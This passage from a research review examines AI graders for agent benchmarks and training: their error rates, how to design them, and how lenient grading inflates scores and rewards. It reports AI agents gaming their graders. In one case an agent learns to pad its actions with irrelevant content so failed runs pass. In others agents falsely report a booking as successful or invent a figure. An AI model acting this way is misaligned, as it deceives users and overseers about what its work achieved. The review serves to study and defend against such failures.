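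Labels also become ambiguous when a subtask turns out to be impossible, for example because a menu lacks the option the agent needs. In the OSWorld-Pro data, people judged the current subgoal impossible in 15.3% of their feasibility labels, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. A grader that misses an impossible subgoal is too strict, because it marks the agent down for failing to do something that couldn't be done. Wang and colleagues used the human labels to decide which subgoals counted in the final scores.

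An agent can also order its work in more than one valid way or reach the same result with different tools. When a human annotator checked 120 of the hard plans in AgentJudgeBench, 9 of the 21 disagreements with the script about tool choice involved equivalent tools or defensible extra calls. Of the graders, QwQ-32B agreed most with the script when it had the correct sequence, but it ranked fourth in agreement with the annotator. One annotator isn't enough to settle which ranking is right.

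Dependence also makes a validation sample less informative than its size suggests. If each run has five failures, and the grader's success at catching them has a correlation of 0.5 within a run, those five carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent failures. The 384 failures from the earlier calculation would be equivalent to only 128 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 5 points to almost 9. Labelling more runs reduces that margin more than labelling more subtasks in the same runs.

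### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark from OpenAI, had all of these problems on a large scale. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide the replication into pass-or-fail criteria, and kept dividing until they thought an expert could judge each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper.

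Grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini as the grader. It judged each criterion separately, reading about 50 million tokens per attempt at a cost of around $66. The final score was a weighted average of these judgments. An all-or-nothing score would not have worked with so many criteria, because even a grader that correctly accepted 99% of the criteria an attempt met would fully approve a perfect replication only about 1.5% of the time, if its errors were independent.

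To test the grader, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's passes that were correct with the share of met criteria that it passed. The grader scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and the researchers judged it a reasonable stand-in for a human.

The test covered only five papers, and the attempts in it weren't typical of agents' work. People or models had written them from scratch or adapted them from the papers' original code. If the grader wrongly passed about one in six unmet criteria, as the test figures might suggest, an agent that achieved nothing would score around 17%. The weakest agent averaged 2.6%, so the grader must have wrongly passed a far smaller share of that agent's unmet criteria. Part of the reason is that attempts automatically failed many criteria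 if they lacked a script to reproduce the results. The test therefore can't provide the error rates needed to correct the agents' scores.

The overall F1 score also hides a large difference between kinds of criteria:

| What the criterion checks | Number of criteria | Grader's F1 | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code looks correct | 3,674 | 0.72 | 35.4% |
| Whether the code ran | 4,076 | 0.82 | 1.8% |
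| Whether the results match the paper | 566 | 0.94 | 0.7% |

The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall. It earned almost all of that on code criteria, where the grader was least reliable. The grader was most reliable on results, but no agent replicated enough of them for this to matter much.

The rubric also left the dependencies between criteria vague. Its order showed that matching a result depended on earlier criteria, such as implementing the method, but not which ones. The scoring would have allowed the grader to fail the code for an experiment and still pass the result that code was supposed to produce. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could specify these dependencies.

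They also tried having the grader score whole branches of the rubric at once. For one attempt, this cut the cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same final score, but results elsewhere were unsatisfactory. They expect more reliable graders to need less finely divided rubrics, which would also leave fewer verdicts to validate.

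## Grader designs that pass fewer failures

Getting reliable verdicts on individual runs, rather than just a corrected overall score, requires a better grader. Researchers have tried changing when the grader sees the run, how it gathers evidence, and whether it decides the final score itself. Any of these changes can also make the grader reject more good work.

### Writing down the standard first

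In the two-step method, which Andrade and colleagues call self-grounded verification, the same model answers two prompts. The first gives it only the task and the opening screenshot, and has it describe how people usually do such tasks. For the phone case, the model might write that a shopper would filter for opaque cases, sort them by price and add the cheapest to the cart. The second prompt contains this description, a warning that parts of it may not apply, and the full run, which the model then grades.

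The table shows the effect on five of the 14 graders, in per cent, with web and desktop tasks pooled.

| Grader | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes accepted, one step | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44 | 54 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62 | 73 | 80 | 83 |
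| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

Failure detection rose for all 14 graders, by 8 to 25 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by 4 to 14. Thirteen graders accepted fewer successful runs, by at most 6 points. Some of those rejections were probably right, because the benchmark's scripts accept careless runs like the purchase of the canvas print. o1 caught more failures and also accepted more successes, so at least for o1, the method does more than raise the threshold for passing.

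The two steps have to be separate, because a model that wrote the description and graded the run in a single step tended to fit the description to the run, and the results got worse. Another model can write the description. Weaker models wrote useful ones for stronger models and for models from other families, and using several different descriptions helped further. Adding extended reasoning to the two-step method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate from 81% to 86% on desktop tasks but made no real difference on web tasks.

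The extra prompt is short, so the method adds few tokens to grading. In a test where the grader supervised a web agent as it worked, the two-step method brought total token use to 2.2 times the agent's own, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary grader. Those totals include the agent's additional work whenever the grader sent it back, so they overstate the tokens used for grading.

Even with this method, GPT-4.1 Mini still passed 35% of failed runs and GPT-5 passed 13%. Andrade and colleagues found that the remaining errors often came from the models' difficulty in combining information from the screenshots with the text, and a better standard wouldn't fix that.

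### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier also sets its standard before it sees the run, but it puts far more work into the evidence. Rosset and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone and checks whether any criteria depend on one another.
2. It scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
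3. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply and notes where the rubric's assumptions turned out to be wrong.
5. It scores the whole rubric again with this evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed. This gives the process score.
6. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for and deducts points for them.
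7. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which gives the outcome verdict.
8. It lists the agent's errors and the step where each occurred.

The verifier scores the run twice because a grader that sees the screenshots may fill in facts the agent never established. A difference between the two scores may mean the agent invented something. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard quality score by 6.2%, but the paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the mismatch.

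The search for side effects covers mistakes that no rubric written in advance could list. One user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent also added the part to the shopping cart. An agent that causes such a side effect nearly always fails on outcome but loses only some of the process points.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better rubrics. Earlier rubrics often included requirements that weren't in the task. For a task about finding a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, the old rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and songs. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under the new rubric, which covered only what the task requested, the same run earned 5 of 6 and passed.

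### Error rates and costs of the verifier

On the 140 runs that in-house experts labelled, the verifier passed 1% of the failures but rejected 32% of the successes. The published rates imply that the agent succeeded on about 58% of these runs, while the verifier would report about 40%. On the 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, the verifier passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes.

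Both sets of figures probably make the design look better than it is, because Rosset and colleagues tuned it on the first set of runs, and the annotators had seen the grader's arguments before they settled the labels for the second. Only about 18 runs in the second set were successful, so the 31% corresponds to five or six runs.

The results also depend heavily on the model. The table shows outcome error rates on the first set, in per cent, when the same model wrote and applied the rubric.

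| Model | False passes | False fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 12 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 25 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 15 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 21 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 28 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 21 | 0.70 |

The verifier's advantage seems to come from both its design and its model, although Rosset and colleagues conclude that it comes from the design alone. On GPT-4o, the verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than WebVoyager's grader did on the same model, and the same was true against WebJudge on o4-mini. But the near-zero false-pass rate also required GPT-5.2, since the same design on GPT-4o passed more than a third of failures.

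Using a stronger model only to write the rubric had mixed effects. With a rubric from GPT-5.2, o4-mini's false passes fell from about nine to four of the 59 failures, but GPT-4o's barely changed.

GPT-5.2 suits cases where a false pass would do serious harm, such as a check before an agent places real orders. GPT-5 looks better for estimating a success rate because its errors are less one-sided, although with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

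The verifier also needs about 65 model calls to grade a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, compared with one for a simple grader. Most of the calls only rate how relevant a screenshot is, which a smaller model can do, and many can run in parallel. The system has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and an expert spent three weeks refining it.

### An AI agent redesigns the verifier

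Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do that expert's work. They kept the code, replaced all the prompts with placeholders, and gave the design principles to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to raise kappa on the 140 runs without raising the false-pass rate, and the system automatically undid any change that raised that rate. A second agent checked that the new prompts didn't contain answers memorised from the test runs.

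Kappa levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. The expert's version reached about 0.7. The paper describes this as roughly 70% of expert quality, although 0.55 is nearer to 80% of 0.7. The agent also had a head start, because the code and the principles already contained much of the expert's design.

The agent mostly adjusted thresholds or tightened the wording after individual mistakes, while the expert looked for a pattern behind many mistakes. For example, the verifier once failed a run because the agent being graded had inferred, without proof, that most courses on a website were free to audit. From several cases like this, the expert derived a general rule for separating minor objections from critical failures. This rule raised agreement much more than the agent's small edits did.

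When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them slightly. Its most useful change was to the code, which now sent the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run.

Some of the apparent progress was noise. The system rejected one change because kappa fell, but a rerun of the earlier version showed that its high score had been lucky. When the agent tried the same change again, the system kept it. All of these comparisons used the 140 runs the expert had also worked on, so they don't show whether the final prompts would do better on new runs.

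### Learning a rubric from earlier runs

RubricForge, described in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, learns its rubric from labelled examples. The grader first uses a generic rubric to grade a batch of runs whose true outcomes are known. A model then uses the misjudged runs and their correct verdicts to rewrite the rubric so that it describes visible signs of success or failure. The system keeps a new rubric if grading with it agrees with the labels on a separate set of runs at least as well as grading with the best earlier rubric. The rubric is final after about 200 grading calls, and each new run then needs only one call.

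The learned rubric for customer-service tasks had five criteria, including error-free use of tools and confirmation that the request had been fulfilled. In one airline task, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The generic rubric passed this run and the learned one failed it.

With the new rubric, false passes fell from nine to six on 52 failed customer-service runs, a difference that could be due to chance. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper says the new rubric over-credits about half as often. On 47 failed shopping runs, false passes fell from 23 to 22.

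Neither version was a useful grader. Both rejected eight of the ten successful customer-service runs. The learned rubric agreed with 77% of the labels in that test, while a grader that failed every run would have agreed with 84%. The training goal may have contributed, because about 86% of the training runs were failures and a rubric could raise its agreement by rejecting more work. Balanced accuracy would have been a safer goal. The grader was also a small model (7 billion parameters), so the method might work better with a stronger one.

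Adding four labelled examples to the generic prompt raised false passes from 9 to 17, so showing a lenient grader a few graded runs can make it more lenient.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also learn from attempts at the task, but they compare several attempts. They turn differences in how the attempts meet the requirements into criteria, then revise any criteria that miss errors or penalise valid alternatives. Revising against a single attempt didn't change the grades, but revising against attempts from three model families did. Most of those latter revisions were judged to be improvements in an audit.

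The advice to write the standard before seeing the run is meant to keep a run from setting the standard for its own grade. That is less likely to happen when the standard comes from comparing several different attempts, so this method conflicts with the advice less than it seems to. A grader could still easily miss a mistake that all the attempts share, because the method looks for differences.

### Taking the verdict out of the grader's hands

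A better rubric doesn't help if the grader finds a fault but doesn't count it in the score, as happened in the planted-fault experiment on research packages. One remedy is to have the model record only whether the agent met each criterion, citing the evidence, and have ordinary code add up the points and apply the pass mark.

The rule can also treat some criteria as required. If H is the set of required criteria, the score could be

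$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_{j \in H} g_j\Big) \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the share of points earned on criterion i, $w_i$ is its weight, and $g_j$ is 1 if the agent met required criterion j and 0 if it didn't. In the invented phone case rubric, an agent that never compared prices could pass with 6 of 10 points. If comparing prices is a required criterion, the same findings give a score of zero.

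In the planted-fault experiment, a rule that gave the lowest score for any critical contradiction would have corrected the grader's score whenever the grader reported one. But nobody ran the experiment with this rule, and a grader that knows the rule might label the same fault as minor.

A fixed rule also can't penalise a fault that the grader mistakes for a strength. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a software library that silently discarded every error and had working passwords written into its code. An AI grader gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. A fixed rule applied to those findings would have deducted nothing for the error handling.

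The same paper gives some evidence that constraints on a grader's output work better than advice. In four rounds, the author rewrote a code-quality rubric with tighter definitions, instructions to verify claims and caps on the score for known defects. Agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 25 of 54 code directories and ended at 23. The author then left the rubric alone and only made the grader write its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 28. The gain is only a few directories, and a model had written the reference scores for 39 of the 54, but the change takes almost no effort.

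The caps in that experiment were only text in the prompt, so the grader could ignore them. A cap in code would apply every time the grader reported the defect. The paper recommends a similar arrangement for automatic changes to prompts, where a fixed check can reject a change that a model approved and the model can't override it. In grading, this kind of veto can reduce false passes but not false fails.

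Each required criterion adds a chance of failing good work. If a rubric has ten of them and the grader wrongly fails each one in 2% of good runs, independently of the others, it rejects about 18% of good runs. A short list of criteria that the work would be useless without is safer than a long one.

### Programmatic checks and planted defects

Code can also check some criteria in place of a model. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this for office tasks such as financial memos and spreadsheets. Scale sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary graders are inadequate.

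Professionals first write a rubric. Scale then writes code to check each item that a program can judge accurately, such as whether a file exists or the totals match, and leaves the rest to an AI grader. Before using a coded check, Scale runs it on a deliberately defective file and confirms that the score falls.

This last test was essential. All 603 programmatic graders written by coding models gave full marks to the correct reference answers. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the single most important number in each document. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% of the score.

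The 25 graders needed a check of the number, while the 13 already had one and only needed to make it a required criterion. Testing a grader on a correct reference answer can't reveal either problem, because a grader that passes everything also gives that answer full marks.

Scale's comparison of its programs with its AI grader is less informative. The programs agreed with the AI grader on 99.5% of the items that the grader passed. But if the grader passed bad work, a program that agreed with it would have passed that work too, and the figure leaves out the items that the grader failed. The programs were more consistent. Given three identical copies of one output, the AI grader returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the program gave the same score each time.

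A planted error can also show whether the grader receives the evidence it needs. Scale's AI grader gave a perfect financial memo half marks because the software that prepared its input left out the charts. The grader marked the chart criteria as met, even though it noted that it couldn't verify the data. After Shi and colleagues at Scale added a model that could read images, the memo scored 0.98. The new version also caught a real error in another memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain.

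Programs are a poor fit for criteria with many valid solutions. Scale gives the example of a scheduling task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, in which a small difference in time or format scores zero, the same as doing nothing. The test set therefore needs unusual but correct work as well as defective work. Otherwise, a grader can score well on it just by being strict.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, tests a wider range of quality. For each of 30 tasks, human annotators made two to four files at different degrees of completion, then compared the rubric's scores with the scores they expected. This can show whether the rubric gives half-finished work too much credit, as well as whether it passes finished work. Six experts spent about 150 hours on the rubrics, even though AI models had written the first drafts.

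Planted defects make a grader easier to test because whoever plants them already knows the correct verdict. A grader that misses them is clearly inadequate. But they may be easier to find than a capable agent's real mistakes, so a grader that catches them still needs testing on real runs.

### Whether to grade each criterion separately

Many of these designs split the work into criteria, but a study from the research organisation RAND recommends giving the grader the whole rubric in one call by default. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using a rubric on four collections of work that experts had graded.

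Two of the collections allow a direct comparison with item-by-item grading. TwistDNA contains 70 runs, scored from 0 to 6, in which AI agents had to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. BioTAQ contains 48 written answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. The table shows the average size of the grading error as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Agent runs, whole rubric | Agent runs, item by item | Biology answers, whole rubric | Biology answers, item by item |
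|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1 | 8.6 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.5 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

On the agent runs, all five models did better with the whole rubric. On the biology answers, the two larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric and the three smaller ones did better item by item. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's large improvement, most of these differences are well within the margins of error.

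The other two collections were student essays and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. For these, the researchers had a model break the rubric into new subcriteria, then fitted the subcriteria's weights to artificial examples. This raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5% on the chatbot responses and barely changed it on the essays. These tests are evidence against letting a model rewrite an expert's rubric, but they provide little evidence about grading the expert's own criteria one at a time.

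The study also measured average error size, not false passes. A method with a smaller average error can still pass more failures if its errors mostly put failing runs just above the pass mark. Dev and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and only one expert graded each agent run.

The results still conflict with those from RuVerBench, where graders became less accurate on coding runs when they judged several criteria at once. The type of criterion is a more likely reason than the length of the records, since TwistDNA's records also run to tens of thousands of tokens. RuVerBench's criteria cover separate facts, such as whether the agent read a file before editing it, and the evidence for each may be in a different place. TwistDNA's scale measures how well an agent completed one task, so a grader may need to see how the parts of the work fit together.

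Grading criteria separately therefore makes most sense for long records with many unrelated requirements, or when a small model has to apply a long list. Applying the whole rubric at once is cheaper, and is a better starting point for a single scale of quality or progress. A stronger reasoning model may also be able to grade unrelated requirements together, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the subgoals of desktop tasks.

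The Universal Verifier combines the two approaches by searching for evidence separately for each criterion and then scoring the whole rubric in one call. The separate searches keep evidence from getting lost in a long record, and the single call lets the grader consider the criteria together. Rosset and colleagues didn't test it against a version that also scored each criterion separately, so it is unclear how much this combination contributed to their results. Anyone with labelled runs can test this by grading the same runs both ways and comparing the false passes and false fails.

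## Effects on benchmark scores, training and safety decisions

A lenient grader inflates benchmark scores. In training, it can teach an agent to repeat mistakes that the grader overlooks. In a safety test, it can make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what counts as a pass.

### Regrading the same runs

Rosset and colleagues' comparison with the Universal Verifier as the reference also shows how much a stricter grader can lower benchmark scores. The table gives success rates for Fara-7B and the GPT-5 agent in per cent, and the drop in percentage points.

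| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own grader | Universal Verifier | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6 | 71.0 | 19.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 13.4 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5 | 39.9 | 22.6 |

The Universal Verifier is also a model, so these drops are disagreements between two graders, not measured errors. In the tests against human labels, it rejected 31–32% of Fara-7B's successful runs. If its error rates were the same on WebVoyager, Fara-7B's true success rate would be about 49–55%, and the benchmark's own grader would still have overstated it by 20 to 26 points.

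The same correction doesn't work for the GPT-5 agent. The Universal Verifier passed 71% of that agent's runs, but a grader that rejects 31% of successes and passes 8% of failures would pass only 69% even if every run succeeded. The verifier's error rates must therefore have been different for this agent.

On WebTailBench, part of the drop may come from the difference between process and outcome scores. The Universal Verifier's process score gave Fara-7B 39.6%, the same as the benchmark's own grader. But the two graders disagreed on 24% of individual runs, and these disagreements cancelled out in the overall score.

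### When rankings survive

The GPT-5 agent stayed ahead on all three benchmarks, but its lead grew from 16 to 33 points on WebVoyager and shrank from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench. If a grader has the same error rates for agents A and B, the reported lead is

$$q_A - q_B = (t - f)(s_A - s_B)$$

where the symbols are those of the correction formula. The order is then correct as long as the grader passes successes more often than failures, but the lead shrinks. If t is 90% and f is 50%, a real lead of 10 points becomes 4, which sampling error can easily hide on a small benchmark.

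The error rates here differed because the benchmarks' graders passed a larger share of the GPT-5 agent's failures than of Fara-7B's. On WebVoyager, the grader passed 72% of the GPT-5 agent's failures and 60% of Fara-7B's, but Fara-7B still gained more from the leniency because it failed about twice as often. On WebTailBench, the gap was wide enough (49% against 25%) that the GPT-5 agent gained more. If both agents had really succeeded on 40% of the WebTailBench tasks, the grader would have put the GPT-5 agent 13 points ahead. Rankings are therefore least reliable when agents have similar success rates but one agent's failures look more like successes.

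In an extreme case, an agent that does nothing can score higher than one that attempts the tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, are deliberately impossible. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so one that returns only empty responses scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

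### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under the checklist, benchmarks that use AI graders should provide evidence of the grader's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and use a design that resists gaming. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in how seven determine whether an agent succeeded. WebArena, for example, used an unvalidated AI grader that accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". This error and a flaw in the text matching together overstated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

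They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the benchmark checked only whether a command to pause the database appeared in the log, not whether the database ran it. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. CVE-Bench ran these checks with scripts, so a benchmark can be very lenient even without an AI grader.

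Benchmarks can also underestimate agents. In OSWorld, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

### Feedback during and between attempts

Some systems use a grader's verdict to determine whether an agent keeps working, so a false pass ends the work too early. Andrade and colleagues tested this by having an agent attempt web tasks, receive a verdict, write notes on what went wrong and try again with those notes. The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds with verdicts from the benchmark's scripts, and by up to 10 points with their two-step grader. With an ordinary AI grader, it rose only minimally and soon levelled off. The ordinary grader missed about half of the failures, so the agent often had no reason to change its approach.

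In a second experiment, the grader supervised agents as they worked. It checked the web agent whenever the agent tried to stop, the desktop agent every five steps, and a simulated robot arm every 20 time steps. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | No grader | Ordinary grader | Two-step grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 45 | 46 | 54 |
| Desktop | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| Robot arm | 24 | 16 | 32 |

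In a small sample, the robot arm completed at least the first of its two subtasks more often with the ordinary grader than with no grader (78% against 68%), but it completed both less often.

False fails did little harm in the web experiment. The two-step grader wrongly rejected good work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually still succeeded after doing more work, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. The ordinary grader approved flawed work on 30% of tasks, and those tasks remained failures. These results favour strict supervision where an agent can safely continue or repeat its work. Strict supervision would be riskier for a purchase, because an agent that wrongly believes its order failed might place it again.

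### How training teaches the fault

The simplest way to train on a grader's verdicts is to keep the runs that passed and have the agent imitate them. The share of bad examples is then one minus the grader's precision. That share would be about 40% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash grader on difficult web tasks, and it was about 1% in the audit of GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks.

Reinforcement learning instead has the agent make several attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

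$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt i, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at the phone case task. One compares prices properly and the other five are careless, but the grader passes the correct attempt and one careless one. Those two attempts each get an $A_i$ of +1.41 and the other four get −0.71, so training encourages the careless purchase as strongly as the correct one. If all six attempts are careless and the grader passes one, that attempt gets +2.24.

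If the grader passes all six, every value is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. When the grader passes only some of the failures, the agent learns whatever made those look better than the others.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* that false passes do more harm than false fails, which mostly slow learning by making rewards rarer. They trained desktop agents using verdicts from Qwen2-VL-7B, which received only the instruction and the final screenshot. Averaged over three benchmarks, agents trained with each reward corrected for the grader's measured error rates had success rates 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the raw verdicts, and 12.6 points higher than before training.

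It is unclear why the correction helped, because it gives the same reward to a true pass and a false one. For a grader with a t of 90% and an f of 30%, it changes the reward for a pass from 1 to about 1.17 and the reward for a fail from 0 to −0.5. The agents may have improved because failure now carried a penalty. Under GRPO, applying the same correction to every reward in a group would have no effect, because the comparison within the group cancels it out.

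### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. The reward was a rubric score from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models also graded the answers, but their grades didn't affect training.

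With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. All three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly passed at each checkpoint, rising from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly passed only 10% of the medical criteria it graded. A validation study done at that point would have greatly underestimated how much of the later improvement was false.

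With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of newly passed criteria that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with one another, but the panel isn't a substitute for experts. It could share blind spots with the training graders, and each set-up was run only once. The errors resemble those in agent grading. In 36% of the wrong passes, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point.

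A better grader didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 86% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

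Training on AI graders' verdicts could similarly push a model's writing further from expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), AI graders preferred model-written sections of academic papers to expert-written ones in 64% to 85% of direct comparisons. With standard AI-written rubrics, they scored the model's version higher every time. With rubrics tuned on expert-written sections, they favored the expert's version.

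An agent can also learn to confuse its grader. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark, an agent trained on rewards from the benchmark's grader learned to add increasingly complex irrelevant content to its actions, which caused the grader to pass failed runs. Adding a style check fixed this. *Checking the Checkers* describes a subtler case, in which 43% of the reward gained during training disappeared once researchers rephrased the model's answers.

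The pattern of false passes can matter more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false-pass rate, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

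Developers can watch for these problems during training by regrading the model's answers every 20 training steps with a stronger grader from a different model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends. If the training score rises while the stronger grader's score falls, the model is probably exploiting the training grader, because a fixed difference in strictness can't make the two scores move in opposite directions.

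### Lenient graders that still helped

Training can succeed even with a lenient grader. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent on AppWorld's app tasks. They tried several sources of reward and measured success on new tasks with the benchmark's unit tests.

| Source of rewards | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 |
| Random | 74.0 |
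| The agent itself, one grading call | 79.3 |
| The agent itself, with reasoning and three unanimous votes | 81.1 |
| Unit tests | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 |

With a single grading call, the agent graded leniently, passing 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 judged unmet and failing only 1% of those that GPT-5.4 judged met. Its false-pass rate rose from 22% in the first quarter of training to 35% in the last. Gandhi and colleagues measured this by replaying a run in which GPT-5.4 had supplied the rewards, so the agent hadn't learned to fool its own grading.

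They suggest that such leniency does limited damage because it mostly narrows the score differences between attempts without changing their order. This fits the GRPO arithmetic, although random rewards produced nearly half of the 9.9-point gain from the single-call version.

How closely a grader agrees with a better one doesn't reliably predict how well training with it will work. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of AI graders. Three frontier models provided the reference verdicts and scored the results. On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored within 1 point of those trained with the grader that worked best, and grading with Gemma cost about 1% as much as grading with the reference models.

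But when an 8-billion-parameter model graded its own answers, its score fell below the untrained baseline, even though it agreed with the reference about as well as Gemma did. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause. Very weak graders also harmed at least the smallest model trained with them.

More accurate grading can still help. Rewards from *VeriCUA* (2026), a grader that actively checks the state of the computer, raised the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in four attempts by 3.2 percentage points. Some evidence also suggests that people notice the improvement from training on AI grades. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in 51% of comparisons and the untrained one in 9%. The figures for a majority of AI graders were 63% and 13%. But the human annotators weren't experts,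 so they may have missed the kind of factual errors that became more common in the medical experiment.

### The direction of error in safety tests

In a test of dangerous capability, the agent passes by doing something dangerous, such as breaking into a web application, so a lenient grader overstates what the agent can do, as CVE-Bench's faulty scripts did. A developer might then add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. Both cost money, but they are usually safer than missing a real capability.

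Leniency has the opposite effect when a test compares two groups, making the model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose researchers are measuring how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, and 50% of novices succeed with the model, compared with 30% without it. A grader that passes 95% of successes and 50% of failures would report success rates of 72.5% and 63.5%, so the measured benefit of the model would be 9 percentage points instead of 20.

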